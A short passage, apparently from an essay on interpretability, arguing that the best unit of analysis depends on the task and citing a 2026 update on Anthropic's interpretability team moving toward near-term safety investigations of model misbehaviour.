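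The best unit may also depend on the job. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing models into components towards nearer-term safety work, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. One interpretable neuron may be enough of a lead for such an investigation. But showing that a behaviour is gone requires finding everything that could still produce it, and the evidence about facts suggests this will usually be a group of neurons.
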